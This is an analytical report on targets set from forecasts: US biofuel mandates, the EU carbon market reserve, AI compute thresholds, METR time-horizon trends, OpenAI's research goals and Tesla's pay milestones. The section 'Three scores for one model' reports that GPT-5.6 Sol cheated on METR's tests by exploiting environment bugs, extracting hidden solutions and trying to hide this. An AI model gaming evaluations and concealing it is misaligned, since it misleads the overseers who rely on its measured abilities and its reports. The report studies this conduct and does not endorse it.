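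An agency that wants an industry to grow may be tempted to forecast growth. EPA wrote that its standard for 2012 "helps drive the production of volumes that will be made available", and that it had balanced uncertainty against its aim of promoting growth. It worried that a lower figure would depress the market for the fuel. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued.

In January 2013 the court ruled for the oil companies on this point. Judge Williams wrote that EPA's method "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". He read "projection" in the law to mean a prediction of what will happen, which Congress had required to protect refiners from having to buy fuel that did not exist. EPA could use producers' estimates if it treated them with caution, and it could depart from the statisticians' figure, but it could not deliberately favor overestimating over underestimating.

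EPA replied that courts had long allowed standards that force an industry to develop new technology. Williams accepted this for standards such as emission limits on diesel engines, where the companies that must meet the standard can do the engineering themselves. Refiners could do almost nothing to make cellulosic plants work, and Williams objected that EPA's policy would fine them if the cellulosic fuel producers failed.

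The court rejected the oil companies' other claim, that EPA should have reduced the wider mandate for advanced biofuels by the same 490 million gallons or so. It accepted that imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could fill the gap. A broad target can be sounder than a narrow one because it can still be met if one technology fails.

A neutral projection, in the court's sense, can still be too high in most years. Suppose the whole industry is one new plant, with a 20 per cent chance of producing 40 million gallons and an 80 per cent chance of producing nothing. The average is 8 million gallons. If EPA projects 8 million, the possible errors balance exactly:

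0.8 × 8 million too high = 0.2 × 32 million too low

Yet output will fall short of the projection four years in five, and has about an even chance of doing so three years running. EPA's misses in 2010, 2011 and 2012 are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they seem, and the agency's own statement of purpose is better evidence. The example also shows that an unbiased projection can still be a target that refiners usually can't meet, which is why they needed the credits as well.

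### When the yearly decision came late

The annual decision worked less well when EPA missed its deadlines. EPA's *Final Volume Standards for 2020, 2021, and 2022* records that the agency completed the volumes for all three years on 3 June 2022, five months after 2021 had ended. EPA had already set volumes for 2020, but it retroactively reduced most of them because the pandemic and other unexpected events had disrupted fuel markets, according to a 2022 briefing by the Congressional Research Service.

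Matching the requirement to actual use protects refiners from an impossible demand, but it also means the requirement can't have encouraged anyone to build a plant. EPA correctly saw this conflict in 2012, although the law did not let it solve the problem by raising its forecast. If a mandate follows an unbiased forecast of production, investors in a new plant learn only what the government already expects them to produce, though they may still gain from knowing that refiners will have to buy it.

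Congress also gave EPA a "reset" power, which lets it rewrite the volumes for later years after a deep enough cut. The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2010 standard had triggered this power for cellulosic fuel, but EPA first used it in the 2022 rule. For over a decade, the agency handled a permanent error in the growth forecast with temporary waivers.

The law contains no volumes for years after 2022. EPA now sets them after weighing a list of factors, and must do so at least 14 months before the year begins. This deadline would give companies more notice if EPA met it. The volumes for 2026 were due by about the start of November 2024, but EPA's list of final standards still had no figure for that year in December 2025.

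### Europe's surplus of carbon allowances

A forecast can also make a legal target too easy. Under the EU Emissions Trading System, factories, power stations and airlines must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments give some allowances away and auction the rest. The total supply is the cap, and companies may save unused allowances for later years.

Lawmakers set the cap for 2008 to 2012 without foreseeing the financial crisis. The recession reduced production and therefore emissions, but the number of allowances stayed the same, so a surplus built up, according to the Commission's account in The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives the official count as 1.75 billion allowances carried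 forward from 2012, though people often put the surplus at about two billion.

The recession does not explain the whole surplus. Companies had also earned or bought about 1.1 billion international credits by paying for emission cuts outside the EU, and had used them in place of allowances. Without the credits, they would have had to use more allowances or emit less. Part of the surplus therefore came from rules that lawmakers had chosen, and a perfect economic forecast would not have removed it.

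Every company could now comply easily, and the allowance price fell. It was well below €10 a tonne when the EU agreed on a remedy in 2015 (Budín, 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*). A company that can buy an allowance for €8 has no financial reason to spend €30 avoiding a tonne of emissions.

The EU first made a one-off correction, holding back 900 million allowances from auctions between 2014 and 2016. It had planned to sell them a few years later, but *Decision (EU) 2015/1814* (European Parliament and Council, 2015) put them into a new Market Stability Reserve instead. The reserve began operating in 2019 and follows a formula.

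### How the reserve works

Each spring the Commission calculates how many allowances were in circulation at the end of the previous year. It adds up the allowances and credits that companies have received since 2008 and subtracts their emissions and any cancelled allowances. The result determines how many allowances governments will auction over the twelve months from September.

| Allowances in circulation | Change to auctions |
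|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | 24% of the total goes into the reserve |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The excess over 833 million goes into the reserve |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Fewer than 400 million | 100 million come out of the reserve for auction |

At the end of 2024, 1,148 million allowances were in circulation, so 24 per cent of them, or 276 million, had to go into the reserve. A year later there were 1,023 million, which was 190 million above the lower limit, so governments will auction 190 million fewer allowances between September 2026 and August 2027.

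The rule in the second row of the table avoids a sudden jump in withdrawals. Before a reform in 2023, the 24 per cent rate applied to any total above 833 million, so a single extra allowance could have removed 200 million from auction. Now the withdrawal starts at zero and rises steadily until it equals 24 per cent of the total, at 1,096 million.

The reserve responds in the same way whether a surplus comes from a recession, a mild winter or a sudden boom in wind power, so nobody has to forecast the economy or work out the cause. But the response is slow. A surplus at the end of December begins to shrink only in the following September, and the adjustment takes until the August after that.

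If the reserve only delayed sales and every withdrawn allowance eventually returned, total permitted emissions would stay at the level set by the original forecast. Since 2023, allowances in the reserve above a certain level have therefore become invalid. The European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* reports that 3.2 billion have been invalidated so far. This is roughly two years of emissions from the companies covered by the system, which have averaged about 1.5 billion tonnes a year since 2013.

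It is also much more than the 1.75 billion left over from 2012, which suggests that the cap stayed too loose long after the recession. If all the invalidated allowances and the 400 million still in the reserve had reached the market, and emissions had been the same, companies would now hold more than four billion spare allowances. In practice the surplus would have been smaller, because cheap allowances would have encouraged more emissions.

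Linking invalidation to the surplus can have perverse effects. Suppose a government announces in 2026 that it will close its coal plants in 2032. Companies expect allowances to be cheaper after the closures, so they save fewer now and emit more. The surplus falls, fewer allowances go into the reserve, and fewer become invalid. A policy meant to reduce emissions has increased the total that companies may emit. If the government instead closes the plants immediately, the surplus rises and more allowances become invalid. The formula responds the same way whether the surplus changes because of expectations or because of a real change in the balance of supply and demand.

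### Changing the formula

According to the Parliament's summary of the 2026 proposal, the reserve has restored the balance between supply and demand. The fall in the surplus is consistent with that claim, but lawmakers also tightened the cap in these years, so the reserve was not the only cause. The Commission now worries more about scarcity in the 2030s, when the cap will be much lower.

In July 2026 the European Commission proposed new settings, described in ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). The withdrawal rate would fall from 24 to 12 per cent from 2028. The limits in the table would fall by 4 per cent a year from 2029, since a surplus of 833 million matters more when the cap is smaller. Releases would also become more gradual when supplies are short.

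Halving the withdrawal rate would slow the response to another forecast error. If 1.6 billion allowances were in circulation and supply otherwise matched demand, bringing the total down to 833 million would take three yearly withdrawals at the present rate and six at the proposed rate.

The definition of the surplus matters as much as the rate. The Commission also wants to subtract the extra allowances that airlines needed between 2012 and 2023, which would lower the official surplus by about 173 million. If that rule had applied to the 2025 figures, about 17 million allowances would have been withdrawn instead of 190 million, even though companies would have held the same number.

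Invalidation has caused more argument. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop invalidating allowances and keep them for future shortages. Carbon Market Watch, an environmental group, warned that this would "neutralise" the reserve's main function and risk another long surplus, according to Carbon Pulse's *Axing MSR ‘invalidation clause’ risks new oversupply shock in EU carbon market* (2026). The Commission presented its plan partly as a response to high energy prices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*.

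On 20 October, negotiators reached a compromise that kept invalidation but raised its threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances. Parliament approved the change on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, and only the Council's formal adoption remained, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*.

Both sides have a case. Stored allowances can prevent a price spike if the 2030s bring a real shortage, but allowances that may return are a weaker correction for a cap that was too high. An automatic rule is also predictable only until lawmakers change it. Companies can predict next year's withdrawal almost exactly once they know the surplus, but they have to guess which formula will apply in 2032, because lawmakers revised the reserve in 2018, 2023 and 2026.

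The July package would also change the cap. Under current law, the yearly reduction is 4.4 per cent from 2028. The package would lower it to 3.7 per cent from 2031 and 1.7 per cent from 2036. *Out of balance*, a policy brief from the German research institute Oeko-Institut, warns that the larger supply could weaken the price signal and leave companies dependent on fossil fuels for longer.

### Counting the computation behind an AI model

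Some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then do more to assess and reduce risks. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The law's heaviest duties fall only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

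These numbers determine who has to comply and, unlike a sales goal, are not something anyone is trying to reach. They rest on a forecast of which models will exceed them in later years. A calibrated threshold would cover roughly the models that lawmakers had in mind.

Four models had passed the 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act. About 30 had passed it by April 2025, four months before the duties took effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports these counts and forecasts how many more models will follow. It cites estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year. At that pace, the largest model in about a year and a half will use ten times as much computation as today's largest.

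To make their forecast, they first project the total computing power the world will devote to AI. Data on past training suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, and a detailed outside forecast suggested 3.4 times. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which produces an average of 4.1. Next they assume developers will spend 40 per cent of the total on training models for release, falling to 30 per cent in 2027. Finally they divide that amount among models of different sizes. In earlier years, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of the training computation, and they assume this will continue.

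They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the middle result and, in brackets, the range that contained 90 per cent of the results.

| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
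| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the actual counts from 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell inside the predicted range. This is encouraging, but the test was less demanding than it sounds because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, used only earlier data to make each test forecast.

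The counts also differ from the number of models that regulators would have to supervise. Some developers release their models only outside Europe, and the Act may not cover image generators. But the database leaves out many less prominent models, and companies that modify an existing model may take on duties under the Act.

### A threshold that follows the largest model

The last column of the table describes a relative threshold. A regulator could look up the largest model every three months and apply the rules to any new model of at least a tenth of that size. The number of models covered each year would then stay at about 15, which would make the regulator easier to staff.

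The two kinds of threshold differ by less than the table's figures of 165 and 15 suggest, because 165 is a cumulative count and 15 covers only one year's releases. The middle forecasts imply about 48 new models above 10²⁵ in 2028, so the fixed threshold would cover roughly three times as many of that year's models as the relative one.

A relative threshold also relies on the assumption that a model's risk depends on how close it is to the frontier, which Kumar and Manning note may be wrong. A model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen remains just as dangerous after someone trains a model twenty times larger, but new models of its size would no longer be covered. One developer could even exempt its rivals' new models by training a much larger one. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and ten rivals' models took 10²⁶ each. The threshold is 5 × 10²⁵, so all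 of them are above it. If the leader then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and rivals can train any number of new models of the old size without crossing it.

### When computation stops measuring capability

Lawmakers use training computation because it is easy to measure and has tended to rise with capability. That connection may weaken as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation and developers train small models on the answers of large ones. A model may also do better when it uses more computation on each question, which a count of training operations does not include.

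Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and fall below the EU's threshold in 2029. A fixed threshold would then both capture many ordinary models, because computing power had become cheap, and miss some models as capable as those it was written for.

Raising the threshold would capture fewer harmless models but miss more dangerous ones. If the EU raised it to 10²⁶ operations in 2028 to keep the number of models manageable, a model just below it would be as capable, on the same assumption, as one that took 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, which is 80 times the original threshold. Lowering the threshold would capture more of the dangerous models but also many more harmless ones. No threshold fixes both faults, because the problem lies partly in using operations as the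 measure. Some companies' own safety policies refer to capabilities directly for this reason, though testing for a capability is harder than counting operations.

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold, or add other indicators, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. In California, the threshold changes only if the legislature passes a new law, though from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the definitions need updating.

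### Three ways to correct a number

| | US biofuel waiver | EU carbon reserve | EU AI Act threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | EPA, every year | Nobody; the formula applies | The Commission, when it sees a need |
| Delay | One month before the year starts, if EPA is on time | 8 to 20 months after the surplus is counted | Usually 3 to 6 months after the Commission acts |
| Scope | One year's volume | The number of allowances at auction | The number and the indicators |

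In theory, the yearly decision is the quickest way to use new information, but it also gives an agency a chance each year to be late or to favour a policy it likes. The court could stop EPA from inflating its forecast partly because EPA had openly explained what it was doing. If an agency did not disclose the same preference, judges would have only a few years of missed forecasts as evidence, and the one-plant example shows how little those can prove.

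The carbon formula leaves no such room in any single year, and indecision can't cause a missed deadline. It suits a carbon market because the number of unused allowances directly measures the surplus. An automatic formula would work less well for AI models, because the relative threshold would keep adjusting to the largest training run even if training computation no longer indicated which models were dangerous.

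A delegated power can replace a measure that has failed, which neither of the others can do. But the Commission has to notice the failure and choose to act, while developers who would lose an exemption argue against the change. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to review the number and no count of models that would require a review. EPA had to cut the cellulosic requirement once its projection fell short, but it took twelve years to carry out the reset, where it had more freedom over timing.

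## How quickly does a target based on an AI capability forecast go wrong?

A target for what an AI model can do needs a test of ability and a forecast of how fast scores on that test will rise. The best-known trend used for such forecasts comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If a developer relied on this trend in February 2025, its forecast could have been off by 14 months within a year.

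### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model's ability by the length of task it can complete. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the time that skilled people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times software, machine-learning and cybersecurity professionals on a set of tasks and has the model attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

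chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time and 64-hour tasks 20 per cent of the time.

A target therefore has to state a success rate. To meet a promise about models "able to do 16-hour tasks", a model needs a 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours if succeeding half the time is enough, but 64 hours if it must succeed 80 per cent of the time. The difference is two doublings, or 14 months if the horizon doubles every seven months.

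METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed started without background knowledge, like new hires.

### A year's error

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose an AI developer promised in February 2025 to have certain safeguards ready before any model's horizon reached 12 hours. That month, its competitor Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR now puts at 60 minutes. Going from one hour to 12 takes 3.6 doublings, or 25 months on that trend, so the developer aimed to finish in March 2027.

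In early February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR measured its time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with the roughly three hours the trend had implied. The capability had arrived 14 months early, when the developer had used 11 of its 25 months. Over that year the horizon had doubled about every three months.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At the bottom of that range the model was still more than five months ahead of the trend, and at the top it was about two and a half years ahead. The old forecast was therefore probably too slow, but the exact size of the error is unclear. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit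 of its ability. He adds that the apparent acceleration in the preceding months could be a statistical artefact.

Between the forecast and the reading, METR also changed its method. In January 2026, it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose only from 56 minutes to 60, so the change explains little of the gap at that end. But the change lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for newer models, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

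A developer that reset its plan in February 2026 could have chosen from three doubling times published by METR, which differ mainly in the year the trend starts. The table shows when models would reach month-long tasks (160 working hours) under each one, depending on Opus 4.6's actual time horizon.

| Doubling time | If Opus 4.6 stood at 66 hours | At 12 hours | At 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | May 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
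| 131 days (since 2023) | July 2026 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | October 2026 | February 2028 | September 2028 |

Even with the central estimate of 12 hours, the choice of starting year for the trend moves the deadline by 13 months. The shortest trend best reflects current methods, but it uses the least data, which makes a long forecast from it more uncertain, as in Farmer and Lafond's model.

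### Forecasters who were too fast, then too slow

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably good arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had a measured horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than its historical rate.

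*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that the company's models' scores on a general index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the extra speed to AI, which would put AI's contribution at a factor of more than 1.45, above Greenblatt's range.

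Cotra, who now works at METR, made her own forecast on 14 January 2026. Her median for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 60 per cent chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours, so one more doubling would reach her median, with ten months of the year left.

Such reversals happen partly because a few model releases determine the trend. A forecast made just before a large jump looks too slow, and one that extrapolates the jump may look too fast when the next model brings an ordinary gain. The growth rate may also be changing. If AI now speeds up its own development, forecasts based on past rates will be too slow, and the error will grow as the models improve.

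The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's 95 per cent interval for the acceleration as a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a project that had allowed 24 months for its safeguards would have between nine and 16 months. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to rising spending and other inputs. The cause matters for later targets because growth that depends on spending will slow if the money runs short.

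Forecasts made in November 2026 still varied widely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, meaning that AI would improve itself at a rapidly increasing rate. But Mother Jones found that even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most thought those risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

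thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. On those odds, a developer that promised safeguards by the end of 2027 would have a slightly better than even chance of finishing first. On Kokotajlo's forecast it would probably be late.

### Good scores on tests, weaker results at work

A forecast can predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about the work the test is supposed to represent. Naam compares projections based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, with data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks that their own staff gave to AI models. He estimates that the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI, with an 80 per cent success rate. The task lengths projected from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33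 times as long for OpenAI.

The choice of an 80 per cent success rate accounts for part of that gap. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that AI agents working alone completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that take four to eight. A curve of METR's form through those two points has a b of about 0.66 and gives a horizon of 2.2 hours at 50 per cent success and about 16 minutes at 80 per cent.

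On METR's tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and about four hours at 80 per cent. The figures for OpenAI's agents were about a seventh of that at 50 per cent and about a fifteenth at 80 per cent. The comparison is rough because it involves different companies and dates, but it suggests that agents become unreliable at shorter task lengths in ordinary research than on METR's tasks.

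Naam also argues that ability at real work is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply, but this is less clear at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 per cent of tasks twice as long in October. The length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. This is only a rough check, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

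The gap between models' performance on tests and at real work can be useful to a developer with a safety commitment, because a trigger based on test scores takes effect before the models are good at the work itself. But a company that pays a bonus for the same score may be paying for an ability it can't yet use.

### When the test changes or runs out of hard tasks

Suppose a contract had promised an OpenAI team a bonus once GPT-5 reached 200 minutes on METR's scale. On 28 January 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes. The next day, METR published new estimates that put it at 214 minutes, although nobody had improved the model.

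The contract could have specified the original set of tasks, but METR's series on that set ends with models from November 2025. A fixed conversion between the old and new scales would not work either, because the change lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent but raised the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent and GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

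Freezing a test also preserves its mistakes. METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors. In March 2026 it corrected another error, this time in its calculations. A contract that allows corrections needs to specify whether a correction can reverse a payment the company has already made.

Sometimes a test can no longer show whether a target has been met. Since May 2026, METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR could tell that Claude Mythos Preview was at 16 hours or more, but not whether it had passed 24. A bonus payable at 24 hours would go unpaid for lack of proof. A safety commitment with the same threshold would not take effect,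 unless it was written to count a model too capable to measure as having crossed the threshold.

By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Five tasks aren't enough to place a model on a scale built from 228. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks can make a 24-hour threshold measurable, but they also change the scale again, so the parties would have to decide whether their old number still means the same thing.

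Scoring the open-ended tasks requires human judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. The best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those grades may describe research ability better than a time horizon does, but two parties with money at stake could easily disagree about them.

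### Three scores for one model

Automatic scoring can require judgement too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The Decoder reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. R&D World gives the model's horizon under three ways of counting the attempts in which it cheated.

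| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR regarded none of these numbers as robust. The first and last differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 89 days and 32 months if it doubles every seven months. A contract that specified the time horizon but not the scoring rule would therefore leave more than a year of expected progress open to dispute.

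METR's usual rule makes sense as a measure of honest performance, because copying a hidden solution doesn't show that a model could have found one. It is less suitable for a safety threshold. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would not reach a 24-hour threshold, even though it may have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on and had shown skill at getting around controls. A developer could reasonably use one rule for awarding a bonus and a more cautious one for deciding when safeguards are due.

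### A goal judged by the company that set it

OpenAI has set two goals for automating its own research: an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported these goals in October 2025, after a livestream by the company's chief executive.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its first target, "according to our measurements". *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of two OpenAI reports with that title, defines a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much help the system may receive.

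Both omissions affect whether the claim is true. If the curve through OpenAI's November figures continued to longer tasks, agents working alone would complete about one three-day task in six. They would do better with a researcher correcting them, and OpenAI's definition allows for direction. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. The claim can therefore be true under OpenAI's definition but false under a stricter reading of "intern".

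OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. OpenAI cautioned that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret.

As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. It could therefore have announced success at several different levels of ability, so the announcement is poor evidence that the October 2025 forecast was accurate, even if OpenAI judged itself fairly.

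The second goal, which OpenAI now dates to March 2028, will have the same problem. Harvey took it to mean a system that can handle entire research projects autonomously. OpenAI's September report describes one that can "work under human supervision" to advance machine learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. A system that runs good projects but needs a researcher to check it every morning would meet OpenAI's description but arguably not Harvey's.

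An outside judge could settle some of this if the company gave it enough access and let it publish its reasons. METR had unusually close access for its study of Anthropic, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check the evidence that persuaded it.

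## How have pay plans and contracts been tied to AI milestones?

Few companies pay executives for reaching an AI milestone. The consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements, the documents that American companies send to shareholders before a vote, for *AI in Incentive Plans*. In the 2026 filings, it found 58 companies, or 2 per cent, that included AI in executives' incentives. About seven of those companies (12 per cent) used an explicit AI metric. The rest made AI part of a broader goal or considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

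Most of these companies reward the adoption of AI, which requires little forecasting of what AI will be able to do. One industrial company based about 5 per cent of its annual incentive on how widely it deployed and used AI. Measuring the wrong thing is a greater danger for such targets than a wrong forecast, since a company can roll out tools that its staff barely use. Pearl Meyer suggests that many other companies expect AI's benefits to show up in sales and profit. If so, their profit targets may already contain a forecast about AI. If a budget assumes that AI will cut costs by 5 per cent and the saving is 1 per cent, executives will struggle to meet their profit target.

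The chip maker Qorvo gave the exploration and deployment of AI tools a 20 per cent weight in its long-term plan for fiscal 2025, but measured the results every year. Equilar's *AI as a Performance Metric* attributes this to the difficulty of setting multi-year targets for a fast-moving technology. Qorvo's only stated reason for the goal was to raise efficiency and cut costs. Recursion Pharmaceuticals gave about a sixth of its annual incentive to a goal to "lead the data and AI revolution" in drug research. That goal is too vague for anyone to calculate the chance of meeting it, so the result depends on how generously the board judges the company's progress.

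### Tesla's twelve steps

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved an award of up to 423.7 million shares to the chief executive, Elon Musk, with about 77 per cent of votes cast in favour. The signed agreement, included in Tesla's regulatory filing *Form 8-K* (2025), divides the award into twelve equal parts and gives Musk ten years from 3 September 2025 to earn them.

Each part requires Tesla to reach a higher market value. The first step is $2 trillion, the next nine add $500 billion each, and the last two are $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion. To meet a step, Tesla's market value must average at least the required amount over both six months and 30 days. Reaching the top step from a little over $1 trillion would take growth of about 23 per cent a year for the whole period.

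Musk must also meet one of twelve operational milestones to earn the first part, any two for the second, and so on up to all twelve. Eight are levels of annual profit before interest, tax and certain other items, rising from $50 billion to $400 billion. The other four are product goals.

| Product goal | What counts |
|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles | Every Tesla vehicle ever delivered |
| 10 million driving subscriptions | Paid access to a system offering "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions", averaged over three months |
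| 1 million robots | Mobile AI products other than vehicles, delivered since the grant |
| 1 million robotaxis | Vehicles in commercial service with no human driver inside, averaged over three months |

The robotaxi goal comes closest to a forecast of AI capability, because Tesla can't meet it until its software drives well enough for the driver to leave the car, though the definition doesn't rule out a person supervising remotely. The subscription goal is partly a sales target. It counts drivers who pay for a system they must watch constantly, as well as those who bought it with a single payment.

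Tesla could meet the robot goal without humanoid machines such as its Optimus, because the agreement does not require a human shape or any particular skill. A million robotic lawnmowers would seem to qualify if they used AI. The vehicle goal depends least on AI. Tesla's chair told an interviewer that the company had delivered just over 8 million cars, so reaching the goal would take about 1.2 million deliveries a year. A new car with a paid subscription that enters service as a robotaxi can count towards three goals.

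Musk could earn nine of the twelve parts without meeting any of the three AI goals, by meeting the vehicle goal and all eight profit goals. But Tesla seems unlikely to earn the required $400 billion a year from cars alone. The market-value steps also depend on AI, because investors may bid up Tesla's shares over robotaxis years before the company builds them.

When Tesla would reach 10 million active subscriptions depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Basenor's *Elon's 2025 Tesla CEO Award*, a shop's blog post and therefore weak evidence, puts the number at 1.28 million in the first quarter of 2026, up by 180,000 in three months. If Tesla kept adding 180,000 a quarter, it would reach 10 million in 2038, more than two years late. If subscriptions kept growing by the same percentage, about 16 per cent a quarter, it would get there in 2029.

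Whether the award is calibrated depends on the odds the board intended. The chair called the goals "very ambitious", which could mean a 30 per cent chance or a 3 per cent one. Meridian (2025) valued the shares at about $141.5 billion on the day of the grant, while Tesla's preliminary accounting value was $87.75 billion. Dividing the second figure by the first doesn't give the probability of success, because Musk must give up $334.09 for each share he receives. He therefore gains only from any rise in the share price since the grant.

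### When Musk can skip the product goals

Musk can earn shares without meeting the required operational milestones if a "Covered Event" outside Tesla's control substantially harms its ability to meet the subscription, robot or robotaxi goal. Examples include wars, pandemics, and government action or inaction that restricts the products. The waiver can take effect only after the third anniversary of the grant, in September 2028, and only if Tesla's average value over a full year reaches the relevant step.

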